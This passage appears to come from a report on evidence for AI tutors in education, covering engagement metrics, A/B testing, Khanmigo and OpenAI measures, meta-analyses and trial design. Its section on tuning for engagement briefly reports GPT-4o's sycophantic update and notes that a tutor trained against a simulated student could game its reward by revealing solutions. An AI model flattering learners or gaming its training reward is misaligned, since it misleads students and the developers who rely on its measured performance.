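Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Students Engage Alike*, studied an AI tutor built into a course platform, using 11,406 enrolments in 200 classes at ten universities and colleges. Although they picked classes where many students had adopted the tutor, 39 percent of those enrolled never opened it. Those who did had a median of five conversations with it in the term.

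The number of users peaked early and then fell, as expected if many students were just curious. Over the same months, the average number of conversations per user rose. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that a smaller group used the tutor more and more. They may be right, but the average could rise without anyone using it more. Suppose 80 students have one conversation each with a tutor in March and 20 have six each, an average of 2. If 60 of the occasional users have stopped by May and nobody else changes, the average rises to 3.5, although total use has fallen from 200 conversations to 140.

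Use also varies with the school calendar. Chen and colleagues classed 31 percent of conversations as exam-driven, and these were concentrated in the last weeks of the term. One professor interviewed by Li and colleagues saw big spikes around assignments in both years of using an AI tutor, while another said that use had "come down a little". A developer that compared September with the week before exams could mistake a rise caused by exams for growing enthusiasm.

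The mix of students changes too. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues report that Khan Academy's main measures of tutoring quality improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas. They think this is because teachers require students to use the platform in term time, while only the keener ones log in during holidays. The tutor itself, Khanmigo, had probably not improved.

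Sometimes the tutor itself has changed. Khan Academy ran over 40 experiments on Khanmigo in five months, and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in the exercise tutor made it give away the final answer about 97 percent less often. Udeshi and colleagues find that after each improvement students quickly discover new ways to coax out answers, and some of the gain disappears. Their experiments usually last a week or two, which may be too short to see how much of the gain remains.

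People can also get better at using a tutor. A student may learn to ask about the step that confuses her instead of typing "idk", and a teacher may learn when to step in. One professor Li and colleagues interviewed usually rewrote the tutor's instructions right after class to clear up points that had confused students. Changes like these could make a tutor more effective as its novelty wears off. The larger second-year effect in the Khanmigo trial might be an example, although chance could also explain it.

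### Telling the causes apart

These explanations predict different patterns in the records:

| Cause | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Use or gains fall as each student gets used to the tutor, whenever she started |
| Students learning to use it | Gains rise with a student's own experience, and newcomers start low even with an experienced teacher |
| Better teaching with it | Newcomers gain more from the start if their teacher has used the tutor before |
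| Product update | Results change for new and old users on the date of the update |
| School calendar | Use rises and falls at the same points every year |
| Different students using it | The average changes, but the same students followed over time do not |

If every class starts in September, a student's third month with the tutor is always November, so a drop in use that month could come from boredom or from the time of year. Starting some classes later helps to tell these apart. Suppose Ines's class starts in September and its use of the tutor falls from 60 minutes a week to 30 by November, when another class starts. If the new class uses the tutor for 60 minutes a week in November, the fall in Ines's class probably came from fading novelty. If both classes are at 30, the time of year is the likelier cause. A school should choose which classes start late at random, since the keenest teachers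 would otherwise go first.

A developer can isolate the effect of an update by leaving a random group of students on the old version for a few months. Separating the effect of students' experience with the tutor from that of their teachers' experience requires a second year, in which some new students have teachers who have used the tutor before and others have teachers who are new to it.

Minutes of use can't show whether students are learning less as the novelty fades, because a student who needs the tutor less after understanding percentages will also use it less. Measuring the change in learning requires repeated tests without AI, in a group with the tutor and a group without it. If the tutor adds 0.05 SD a month, the gap between the groups' average scores should be about 0.05 SD after one month and 0.20 SD after four. If the tutor helped only in the first month, while it was new, and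 students keep what they learned, the gap will still be 0.05 SD after four months.

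## Tuning tutors for engagement

Developers decide what to change in an AI tutor by looking at usage records and ratings, and after many rounds of changes the tutor comes to fit whatever they measure. If they measure minutes of use or star ratings, they may end up with a tutor that students use a lot and like, whether or not it teaches them more.

### How a product comes to fit its measure

Developers usually tune tutors with A/B tests. They randomly give some users the current version and others a changed one, compare the two groups for a week or two, and keep the change if the chosen measure improves. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the change raised the measure, but the test doesn't show whether the measure is a good one.

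A two-week test can't show what students will know in two months, so developers rely on a proxy measure, such as messages sent, star ratings or retention (the share of users who come back after, say, 30 days). A company that sells subscriptions has an obvious reason to target retention. But a team with that target will drop a change that makes students think harder if a few of them quit, even if the rest learn more.

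*AI-Driven Interface Design for Intelligent Tutoring System Improves Student Engagement* (2020) reports an experiment in which a tutoring company randomly showed about 19,000 users one of two page designs. The second design increased the share of paying users by 11 percent, profit by 13 percent and the number of free questions people tried by 7 percent. The paper describes these increases as better student engagement, but none of them shows whether anyone learned more.

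Developers can also train the model itself on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, so that it produces more answers of the kind people liked. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users and flatter them. OpenAI later said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. Before the release, its own evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. A sycophantic tutor might tell Ines that 20 percent is "very close" when the answer is 25, and let her move on.

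### The best-rated of 20 tutors

Suppose a team builds 20 variants of a tutor, asks students to rate them and releases the one with the highest rating. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the winner will be about 1.87 SD above the average variant in rating. Its expected advantage in learning is that figure multiplied by the correlation between rating and learning across the variants. With a correlation of 0.3 or −0.2, this gives:

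0.3 × 1.87 ≈ 0.56 SD

−0.2 × 1.87 ≈ −0.37 SD

In the first case the ratings are useful, because the top-rated variant has about a 72 percent chance of teaching better than the average variant. A team that could measure learning perfectly would still do better, gaining the full 1.87 SD. In the second case the chance is only about 35 percent, and the team would do better picking a variant at random.

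These standard deviations describe differences between variants, not between students. If the variants' effects on test scores have an SD of 0.05 student SDs, the winner would raise scores by about 0.03 student SDs in the first case and lower them by about 0.02 in the second. One such choice does little harm, but developers make dozens, and the harm can add up. Testing more variants also increases the expected harm when ratings and learning are negatively correlated. The best-rated of 100 variants would be about 2.5 variant SDs above average in rating, and with a correlation of −0.2, it would be expected to fall 0.50 variant SDs below average in learning.

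Nobody knows the correlation between ratings and learning for AI tutors. If it resembles the figure of about 0.1 for university instructors, the best-rated of 20 variants would have an advantage of 0.19 SD in learning. The correlation could also change as the tutor improves. At first, ratings might rise because the explanations get clearer, which also helps students learn. Once all the variants explain things clearly, the easiest way to get a better rating may be to give away more of the answer.

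### Whether students prefer answers

Ratings would be a particularly bad guide to learning if students preferred tutors that gave them the answers. The direct evidence on this is limited, and some of it suggests the opposite.

Surveys differ on whether students prefer direct help or hints. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* that 68 percent of 90 students preferred direct help with programming, while 62 percent of 50 educators preferred indirect help. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of 330 students, 66 percent chose hints that would let them continue thinking, and 55 percent wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly.

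Students may want different things from a tutor when homework is due. When short of time, those interviewed for *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) resisted sequences of questions they couldn't skip. They were open to learning the material deeply, but wanted to decide when it was worth the time.

Students' ratings of feedback they received are better evidence than their general preferences. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied two AI tutors in a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, where students could rate the feedback they got after a failed attempt. When a tutor revealed the answer, students applied more of its advice correctly on the next attempt (68 percent versus 51 percent in one semester, 79 percent versus 53 percent in another), probably by copying. But they were not significantly more likely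 to rate the feedback helpful. The tutors rarely revealed answers, so the study could have missed a moderate preference for them.

In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, adults rated the more demanding tutor higher. Those whose tutor questioned them after each mistake found the session more interesting and less frustrating than those whose tutor gave the answer with an explanation, by nearly 0.4 SD on each measure. They practised for about 13 minutes instead of 7, but they also felt they had learned more, and they did learn more of the skills they practised. Anyone choosing between the tutors by ratings would therefore have picked the one that taught those skills better. However, the participants were paid volunteers, and the tutor told them the answer if they were still stuck after six replies.

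Other kinds of extra effort are less popular. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025) reports that students who had to reflect before getting an AI hint wrote more thoughtful reflections than students asked to reflect afterwards, but were less satisfied with the hints.

How students use a tutor may be more worrying than what they say about it. Knowledge at Wharton describes a three-month study in chess clubs. Students who could ask an AI for help at any time improved by 30 percent, while those whose system decided when to help improved by 64 percent. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the students with help on demand knew they were relying on it too much but used it more and more. A developer looking only at usage records would have seen growing engagement.

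None of these studies gave some students an answer-giving tutor and others a guarded one for several months to see which they kept using. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that tuning for ratings or retention pushes tutors toward giving answers away, though this is plausible.

### Two trials that raised engagement

Engagement is still necessary, because a tutor can't teach students who don't use it. Two recent randomised projects raised it in different ways. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, added human helpers to sessions on an unnamed AI reading platform. Chung and colleagues changed which problems students practised in a Python course in Taipei.

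| | Reading trials in two districts | Python trial in Taipei |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 174 and 181 | 770 |
| Given to both groups | Same reading platform | Same lessons and chatbot |
| Given to one group | A human helper | Problems chosen by an algorithm |
| Change in engagement | 71% and 80% more stories read per week | More time and attempts on about the same number of problems |
| Effect on test scores | −0.05 and −0.13 SD, neither distinguishable from zero | 0.15 SD |

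In the reading trials, elementary-school students were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle-school students in the other. They greeted the children, encouraged them, fixed technical problems and ended with a short reflection, but didn't teach reading. These activities left about 15 minutes of each session for the platform, compared with 30 for children working alone.

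Even so, the children with helpers used the platform more. Those working alone averaged only 2.2 minutes a week in one district and 5.2 in the other, and nearly half never used it. Helpers added 1.0 and 4.4 minutes a week, respectively, although the smaller increase could be due to chance. Children with helpers also read 71 percent more stories in the first district (0.48 a week versus 0.28) and 80 percent more in the second (2.05 versus 1.14).

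Over the whole study, the helpers added about 22 minutes of use per child in one district and 98 in the other. When students hardly use a product to begin with, even an 80 percent rise in engagement can add little time. The platform's provider says students typically start to benefit at 30 minutes a week. The trials had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect on reading only if it was at least about 0.24 SD in the first district or 0.40 SD in the second, which is more than anyone should expect from an extra hour or two. So the trials don't show that engagement is useless for learning.

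Students in the Taipei trial did much more practice for the algorithm to improve, because they had to finish the homework to earn a certificate that counted toward college applications. The algorithm estimated each student's skill and chose her next problem from four levels of difficulty, while the other group's problems went from easy to hard within each module. A language model helped by assessing how many serious attempts a student had needed and whether she was using the chatbot to understand the problem or just to get the answer.

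At the end of the five months, students took a written exam in person without digital devices. The gain of 0.15 SD has a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. It came almost entirely from beginners, who gained 0.22 SD, while students with some Python experience gained 0.01 SD. The researchers excluded 277 of the 1,047 participants for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating, but found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. Because the exam wasn't delayed, the trial didn't measure how much students still knew months later.

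Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to engagement, because students with the algorithm spent more time and made more attempts without completing more problems. In their analysis, the extra time could account for the whole gain. They don't call this proof, because they didn't assign time at random. The extra time might also be a by-product of better practice. Students with the algorithm got harder problems on average, which take longer, and the evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain comes from a pilot with only 28 students.

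The algorithm is worth copying because it raised exam scores, and the same gain would have made it worth copying even if students had spent no more time practising. This trial doesn't show that anything that adds practice time will raise scores, since badges or reminders might add just as many minutes without giving students problems that suit them.

### What developers measure now

Some developers have moved beyond minutes and ratings. Their newer measures differ in whether a real student has to work without AI, and in how long after the tutoring:

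| Measure | Does a student work without AI? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, messages and ratings | No | During or just after use |
| Khan Academy's next-item correctness | Yes | Later in the same session |
| OpenAI's measurement suite | Mostly no, though it can include exam scores | Over months |
| Rubric benchmarks | Usually no student takes part | Often before release |
| Simulated students | No real student takes part | Before release |

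### Next-item correctness and the new Khanmigo

Khan Academy's main measure for its exercise tutor is next-item correctness, which is whether a student who gets help from Khanmigo correctly answers the next problem she tries in the same exercise and session without it. This is much better than counting messages, because the student has to answer a problem on her own. When Udeshi and colleagues moved Khanmigo's mathematics checker to a newer model, next-item correctness rose by about 3 percent, though the true change could have been close to zero. The number of turns per conversation fell by about 4 percent, so a team trying to maximise conversation would have rejected the change.

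Khan Academy adopts a change if its testing platform estimates a more than 95 percent chance that the change is an improvement and other measures, such as mathematical errors, don't get worse. Under this rule, telling Khanmigo about a student's recent attempts raised next-item correctness by 3.4 percent, and having it review earlier skills the student hadn't mastered raised it by 2.7 percent. Some of the gains from such tests will be luck, because about two of every 40 changes that make no difference would still pass the 95 percent threshold.

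The measure also leaves out students who don't try another problem alone. Suppose 60 of 100 tutored students try one and 36 solve it, a rate of 60 percent. A new version of the tutor then frustrates ten of the weakest of those 60, and they leave. Only two of the ten would have solved the problem, so 34 of the remaining 50 do, and the rate rises to 68 percent although nobody has learned more. Counting the students who left or asked for help again would reveal this.

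Success minutes later may also fade. In the Chattanooga experiment, the rule requiring three correct answers in a row greatly increased success inside the software but made no difference a week later. Khan Academy can't easily check for this with its usual tests, because most of them randomise by conversation. The same student may use both the old and new versions of the tutor, and a later exam would reflect both.

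A change to a tutor can also improve one sensible measure while worsening another. One change to Khanmigo made it give away the answer 86 percent less often, but cognitive engagement, a measure of whether students reason actively in the chat, fell by 18 percent. Udeshi and colleagues think students responded to the stricter tutor by asking for the answer more often. A test a few weeks later could have shown whether the stricter version still taught them more.

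Measurement can't help students who ignore the tutor. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that around 15 percent of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. The redesigned Khanmigo offers help without being asked, guides students through assignments, and behaves differently before and after they attempt a problem. Khan told Chalkbeat that the Tennessee trial had shown "how much motivation matters".

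Khan Academy planned to give all its partner districts the new version in summer 2026. Asher and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for optimism, since their tutor also stepped in after mistakes, and learners corrected 64 percent of their errors with its help. But a tutor that starts conversations will have more of them whether or not students want its help, so the number of messages is an even worse measure of success for the new Khanmigo than for the old one.

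### OpenAI's measurement suite and the Estonian trial

OpenAI developed its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford after the mixed results of its study mode trial. The suite's software finds "learning moments" in conversations with ChatGPT and grades whether the learner achieved her objective and whether the AI followed good teaching principles. It then tracks changes in the same learner over time, in things like persistence, planning and recall. It also includes established tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, which students take through ChatGPT.

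Following learners for months is better than measuring a single session. But most of these signals come from conversations with the AI, so they miss the persistence of a student who closes ChatGPT and works out a problem on paper. The grade for achieving an objective could also be misleading if her objective was to finish her homework. Recall of earlier conversations is closer to a delayed test, provided she can't look anything up. OpenAI says the suite can include exam scores where schools provide them, and those scores should take priority when judging whether a tutor works.

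A randomised trial in Estonia is testing the suite with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. They use a version of ChatGPT, built for the national AI Leap programme, that asks questions before helping. According to Apolitical, the developers continually test it against 19 criteria written by Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it asks students to explain their reasoning. Early feedback from the roughly 900 students who tried it in late 2025 was that they liked being asked questions instead of being given answers.

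Students across the country got access in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week, or less than a fifth of all students in the programme. As in Maryland, even a useful gain for weekly users would barely raise the average for everyone with access.

Apolitical reported that the effect on learning was not yet known and that findings were due later in 2026. No results appear to have been published by early December. The programme gave every upper secondary school access from the start, which makes it hard to compare students who have the app with similar students who don't. The trial may more easily show which version of the app works better, or for whom, than whether using the app is better than not using it.

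### Rubrics and simulated students

Developers can also score a tutor without testing it on students. A rubric benchmark collects the tutor's replies to examples of students' work and scores them on criteria such as finding the mistake, withholding the answer and suggesting a next step. Another language model often does the scoring, and it needs to be trained to judge tutoring. In *MathTutorBench* (2025), scoring models trained on examples of good and bad tutoring did better than models trained on people's general preferences.

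Rubrics are good for identifying bad tutors but less useful for choosing between good ones. Both of the Berkeley tutors that Niousha and colleagues studied met each of eight criteria in at least about 88 percent of their messages. Students were more likely to act on messages that met the criteria, but for most criteria they were hardly more likely to apply the advice correctly. Khan Academy had a similar problem with its own test sets of around 100 examples. Khanmigo soon scored above 80 percent on many of the sets, and they were too small to detect further improvement.

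A simulated student is a language model that plays a learner. Developers can use one to run thousands of tutoring conversations and train the tutor on the results. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a tutor trained partly on whether the simulated student could solve the problem after the conversation. The tutor could raise that score by revealing the solution, so the researchers also rewarded good teaching behaviour. They acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a delayed test of transfer.

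*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes a trade-off between rewarding a tutor frequently during a conversation and rewarding it for delayed outcomes. Frequent rewards are easy to train on but also easy to game. Delayed outcomes are closer to learning, but they are noisier and depend on the model simulating the student. A model playing a student who can't calculate percentages can probably already calculate them, so its improvement may be weak evidence of what would help a student like Ines.

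Simulation can still be useful if developers check the result with real students. The Taipei algorithm simulated many sequences of problems and chose the one its model of learning predicted would work best. That model was only a rough guess at how students learn, but students who used the algorithm did better on a paper exam.

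## Pooled estimates and the size of effects

A meta-analysis sums up scattered results like these in one number by converting each study's result into an effect size and averaging the effect sizes. The average can be more precise than any single study's estimate, but it means little unless the studies measured roughly the same thing, and studies of AI and learning often measured different things.

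### How pooling works

Larger studies usually count for more, because chance affects their results less. Suppose a large study of a tutor finds a gain of 0.10 SD with a standard error (the typical size of chance errors) of 0.05, and a small study finds 0.60 SD with a standard error of 0.20. If both are estimating the same true effect, each gets a weight of 1 ÷ (standard error)², which is 400 for the large study and 25 for the small one:

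(400 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.60) ÷ 425 ≈ 0.13 SD

AI tools, students and tests differ so much that the true effects probably differ between studies. Researchers therefore tend to use a random-effects average, which adds the variance of the true effects to each study's squared standard error before calculating the weights. If the true effects have an SD of 0.20, the weights become about 23.5 and 12.5, and the average rises to 0.27 SD. The small study now has about a third of the weight instead of a seventeenth, so any bias in small studies shifts the average much more.

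### Mixing different tests and products

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. The average effect on exam scores was 0.14 SD, with a plausible range of −0.18 to 0.47. But three of the ten studies let the AI group use AI during the exam. The average effect was 0.76 SD when the exam allowed AI and −0.06 SD, indistinguishable from zero, when it didn't.

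The pooled 0.14 SD doesn't represent the effect in either the studies that allowed AI or those that didn't, and it depends on how many of each the search found. With seven studies that allowed AI and three that didn't, the average would have been about 0.5 SD, even if nobody had learned any more. Maier and colleagues explain the split clearly in the paper, but the abstract gives only the pooled figure.

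Pooling different products causes a similar problem. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, updated every two months. The November version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and reports an average effect of 0.52 SD, with a range of 0.32 to 0.72. This average is more than eight times the yearly effect of Khanmigo in Tennessee.

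The 0.52 average covers more than AI tutors. The meta-analysis also includes studies of group work with AI and of lessons that teachers prepared with AI, where students may never have used it themselves. Some of the studies lacked random assignment. Effects were larger when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons than when it replaced them, which may partly reflect extra teaching, as in the Nigerian and Ghanaian trials. A school would learn more from the studies that resemble its own plan than from the average.

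### The retracted meta-analysis

The best-known pooled estimate comes from a May 2025 meta-analysis of 51 ChatGPT studies by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University. They reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.87 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 81st, and recommended using it widely across grade levels. An effect that large would make a general chatbot more effective than the intelligent tutoring systems that Kulik and Fletcher reviewed.

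Most of the studies were small and short. Chung and colleagues counted 44 that measured learning performance, and 31 of those lasted eight weeks or less. The typical group had about 36 students.

In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 51 articles. One was a duplicate, one had itself been retracted, one had no comparison between an experimental and a control group, and one was another meta-analysis. In two more, students never used ChatGPT themselves. Of the remaining 46 comparisons, 36 measured learning directly, for example with a test or a marked essay. In eight of those, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test.

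A similar meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues covered 62 studies and found an average effect of 0.70 SD. Seven of its comparisons were of this kind. In one, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand. The ChatGPT group's score is very weak evidence of how well those students could translate on their own.

Lawson and colleagues also checked whether the two groups had the same teaching methods, practice and study time apart from ChatGPT. Only three of the 46 comparisons in Wang and Fan's set clearly met this strict standard, and most of the others failed because information was missing. Counting unclear cases as passes raises the total to 29. But where the teaching methods clearly differed, they favored the ChatGPT group in 16 of 17 comparisons, for example by giving it feedback that the control group didn't get.

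Other critics responded much sooner. Six days after publication, Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues posted a reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, in which the estimated benefits were much smaller and there was no longer evidence for them. Another critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, reported many errors in the data taken from the studies and urged the journal to consider retraction.

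The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. According to Strohmaier and colleagues, the notice cited discrepancies that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and conclusions. The 0.87 figure is therefore not reliable evidence, even where articles written before the retraction cite it. The retraction doesn't show that ChatGPT has no effect. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, argue that averages from studies this poorly described could be too high or too low.

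O'Neill (2026) audited 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education and found serious problems in every one, according to Strohmaier and colleagues.

### Publication bias

A preference for publishing significant results, which probably inflated the early figures on student ratings, can also bias a meta-analysis that contains no errors. Suppose a tutor truly raises scores by 0.10 SD, and many teams test it with 36 students in each group. The standard error is about 0.24 SD, so a gain must reach about 0.46 SD to be statistically significant. Only about 6 percent of the teams will find a gain that large. If journals publish only those results, the published gains will average about 0.56 SD, and pooling them will give an estimate that looks precise but is more than five times the true effect.

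Researchers look for this bias by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, but different checks can disagree. In *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025), one test showed a clear small-study pattern in the results for "qualification", which roughly means knowledge and skills. A second method, which estimates how many studies are missing, estimated that none were. By the paper's calculation, it would take 4,583 unpublished studies with no effect to make the average effect non-significant. This is some reassurance that the effect isn't zero, but it doesn't show whether the effect is 0.1 or 0.5 SD, which a school needs to know.

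Small studies can also have larger effects for reasons other than bias. A team with 30 students can supervise each one closely, which a district with 3,000 can't do. The larger effect would then be real, but the district shouldn't expect to get the same result.

### A stricter pool of 14 experiments

Contractor and Reyes pooled other people's experiments to see how their own result compared. They included only studies that assigned people at random, tested them without AI, and compared AI with no AI rather than with alternatives such as human tutoring or structured hints. Each study also needed at least 50 participants, all of them students, and had to report an effect size and a margin of error, or enough information to calculate both.

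Fourteen studies met these rules, and their average effect was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. This is the most useful pooled figure for judging whether students learn more when they can use AI, because every score comes from a student working alone. The average effect is less than a quarter of Wang and Fan's.

The range reflects uncertainty about the average, and a new tutor's effect could easily fall outside it. The 24 estimates in the pool run from −0.19 SD, for plain GPT-4 in Turkey, to 0.86 SD, for engineering students who followed a structured sequence of prompts. Only four of the 14 studies involved schoolchildren learning mathematics, physics or English in or around school, and four others involved medical or dental students.

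The largest study in the pool is a 2026 trial by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms either to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Students in the Gemini classrooms worked in pairs toward goals set by the teacher and had class discussions. On a test without AI, they scored 0.26 SD higher than students in the other classrooms. This result is encouraging, although the trial tested a reorganised lesson as well as an AI tutor.

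The small studies in the pool report suspiciously large effects. A simple average of each study's estimates gives about 0.36 SD for the seven studies with fewer than 200 students and about 0.1 SD for the seven larger ones. Publication bias could explain the difference, and so could subject matter, since all four medical and dental studies are among the small ones. I would expect the effect of a large school programme to be closer to 0.1 SD than to 0.19 SD.

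The inclusion rules also affect the pooled result. They exclude the software developers and online adults who did worse after using AI, because those people weren't students. They also exclude the Harvard physics trial, in which the AI group did better, because its control group had active teaching. The pool provides little evidence on lasting learning, since only one of the 14 studies is listed with a separate retention test. In that study, 69 young beginners practised Python with or without an AI code generator. Those with AI did 1.67 SD better during practice and no better on a test straight afterwards. A week later they did 0.41 SD better at modifying code, but this gain was only marginally significant.

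### Stanford's reviews

Stanford's reviewers describe the evidence without calculating an average effect. In March 2026, Fesler and colleagues reported 20 strong causal papers out of more than 800. Walker and colleagues added 32 in an update that Stanford's AI Hub for Education published on 10 November. They started from 868 newer papers, of which 201 were randomised trials or had another design meant to show cause and effect. A language model did the first screening, then researchers read 97 papers and accepted about a third. Of the combined 52 papers, 42 concern tools for students.

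Results on tests taken without AI are mixed. Students who have AI produce their work often do worse later. Those who use it to explain material or guide practice sometimes do better, but several trials found no benefit over ordinary materials. In one Spanish experiment, students whose access to AI depended on an adaptive system scored higher in reading than students with unrestricted access, but not significantly higher than students with no AI.

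The update also weakens the case for always withholding answers. In a study of 199 American college students, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave one group an immediate answer with an explanation and the other encouragement and hints first. The group that got immediate answers scored higher on the later test. The hints came from the AI, whereas teachers had designed those in the Turkish trial, so the quality of the hints may matter more than whether a tutor gives them.

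Walker and colleagues found gains that were still present three days to a week later, but none that were shown to last longer. They judge the strength of evidence more by a study's design than by its size. One of the new trials had 24 students. With 12 in each of two groups, the plausible range for the effect extends about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so such a trial can fail to detect a benefit of any realistic size. Counting the papers that found an effect is therefore a poor way to use the review.

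### Is 0.1 SD a large effect?

A common benchmark comes from Matthew Kraft (2020), who collected 1,942 effects from 747 randomised trials of educational programmes that used standardised tests. Contractor and Reyes report that the median effect was 0.10 SD. By this standard, Khanmigo's 0.06 SD a year on a district test is a little below the median, and a gain of 0.2 SD on such a test would be impressive.

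Kraft's median is a poor benchmark for effects on narrower tests. Contractor and Reyes use it to call their immediate gain of 0.28 SD large, but their test had five questions on a topic students had just studied. Half an hour of reading and writing about gene editing without AI raised scores on the same test by 1.02 SD, about ten times Kraft's median. Contractor and Reyes also make a more sensible comparison with the study session itself, finding that AI access added roughly a quarter to what students gained without it.

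The median also only describes what past programmes achieved. Those programmes had very different costs and served children of different ages, and a school could run a programme with an above-median effect and still waste its money.

### Why months of learning mislead

Developers and researchers often convert effects into months of learning because few people know what a standard deviation is. The conversions are wildly inconsistent. This table applies three of them to the same gain of 0.10 SD:

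| Conversion | Effect | Stated equivalent | 0.10 SD at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, for Goblins in Arizona | 0.11 SD | About 3 months | About 3 months |
| Chung and colleagues, for Python in Taipei | 0.15 SD | 6 to 9 months | 4 to 6 months |
| World Bank paper, for Copilot in Nigeria | 0.31 SD | 1.5 to 2 years | 6 to 8 months |

As with the Nigerian figure, the number of months depends on the assumed yearly growth. If young children gain 1.0 SD a year in reading and teenagers gain 0.2 SD, then 0.10 SD equals about five weeks of learning for the children and six months for the teenagers. The developer of a tutor for teenagers can therefore advertise more months for the same effect. The unit makes even less sense for a new subject, because Taipei students who would otherwise have had no Python lessons don't have a normal year of Python to compare with.

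A report that gives effects in months of learning should also give the effect size, the test and the assumed yearly growth. Percentiles are easier to check because, if scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.10 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th at any age.

### Cost per unit of gain

Dividing cost by effect makes cheap and expensive programmes easier to compare. At about $15 per student per year for a gain of about 0.06 SD, each 0.1 SD from Khanmigo in Tennessee cost

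$15 × (0.1 ÷ 0.06) = $25

If intensive human tutoring costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3 SD, each 0.1 SD costs $1,000. The cost per 0.1 SD for Khanmigo is very uncertain. It would be $75 based on the first-year effect of 0.02 SD and about $19 based on the second-year effect of 0.08 SD. If the true effect is zero, Khanmigo would not be cost-effective at any price.

The $25 also applies only to a school that already runs supervised remedial sessions. A school without them would have to pay for staff, perhaps $600 per student if a teacher on $40 an hour took groups of six for 90 hours a year. The 0.06 SD wouldn't apply to that school either, because it is the gain over other remedial sessions, and introducing sessions where there were none might achieve much more.

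If half the gain fades out within a year, each 0.1 SD that remains has cost twice as much. Buying five licences per student also wouldn't give a district five times the effect, so the expensive tutoring may still be the better choice for students who are years behind.

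## Designing a credible trial

Suppose 40 middle schools, each with about 50 seventh-graders, are thinking of buying an AI mathematics tutor and agree to test it for a year first. A good question for their trial is whether seventh-graders who are offered the tutor for a year do better on a mathematics test taken without AI the following September than they would have done with their school's usual teaching. This wording settles the students, the length of the programme, the outcome and the comparison before anyone has seen a score. "Does it work?" would be too vague, because almost any result could count as a yes.

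### Three groups

The schools also want to know what the AI adds to ordinary practice software, so they need three groups. One carries on as usual, another gets software with exercises, written hints and worked solutions, and the last gets the same software with the AI tutor turned on.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Software with AI against usual practice | The effect of buying the whole package |
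| Software without AI against usual practice | The effect of the exercises and the routine |
| Software with AI against software without it | What the AI adds |

The Tennessee trial had no group with the software alone.

Both software groups should practise for the same number of minutes, not the same number of problems. In the Chattanooga experiment, Oreopoulos and colleagues gave everyone one class period, and students with the AI completed about one fewer question on the first exercise. If everyone had done a fixed number of problems, the AI group would have studied longer, and the extra time could have explained any gain.

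### Drawing the groups

The researchers pair schools with similar past scores and toss a coin for each pair, so that 20 schools get the software and 20 carry on as usual. In the software schools, the program randomly turns the AI on for half the students when they first log in.

Assigning the software to whole schools makes sense because it changes how teachers plan lessons, and colleagues share plans. The AI is easier to give to individual students, and comparing classmates keeps the teacher the same. The Chattanooga experiment assigned students individually in 20 schools, but only for one class period. Over a year, students without the AI will sometimes look at a neighbour's screen. If a pilot finds a lot of this, randomising whole classes would be safer, though the trial would then need more students.

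Schools should finalise their class lists before random assignment. At one Tennessee school, staff moved students between grades in a way that broke the random assignment, so Oreopoulos and Low left the school out. As a check, they reconstructed the original assignment and added the school back, which changed the estimated effect per term only from 0.040 to 0.043 SD. In a smaller trial, one such school could change the estimate much more.

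Schools may be more willing to risk being assigned to the usual-practice group if schools in that group get the software free the following year. If those schools start using it before the September test, the trial will lose its comparison group.

### Chatbots at home

Many students in the usual-practice schools will already be using AI. According to the SCALE Initiative's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, up to 84 percent of American high school students were using it for schoolwork by mid-2025, though the share may be lower in seventh grade.

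When a trial is meant to help a school decide whether to buy the tutor, chatbot use at home belongs in the comparison, because the school's students will have chatbots whether or not it buys the tutor. If the tutor leads some students to stop pasting their homework into ChatGPT, the trial should count that as a benefit.

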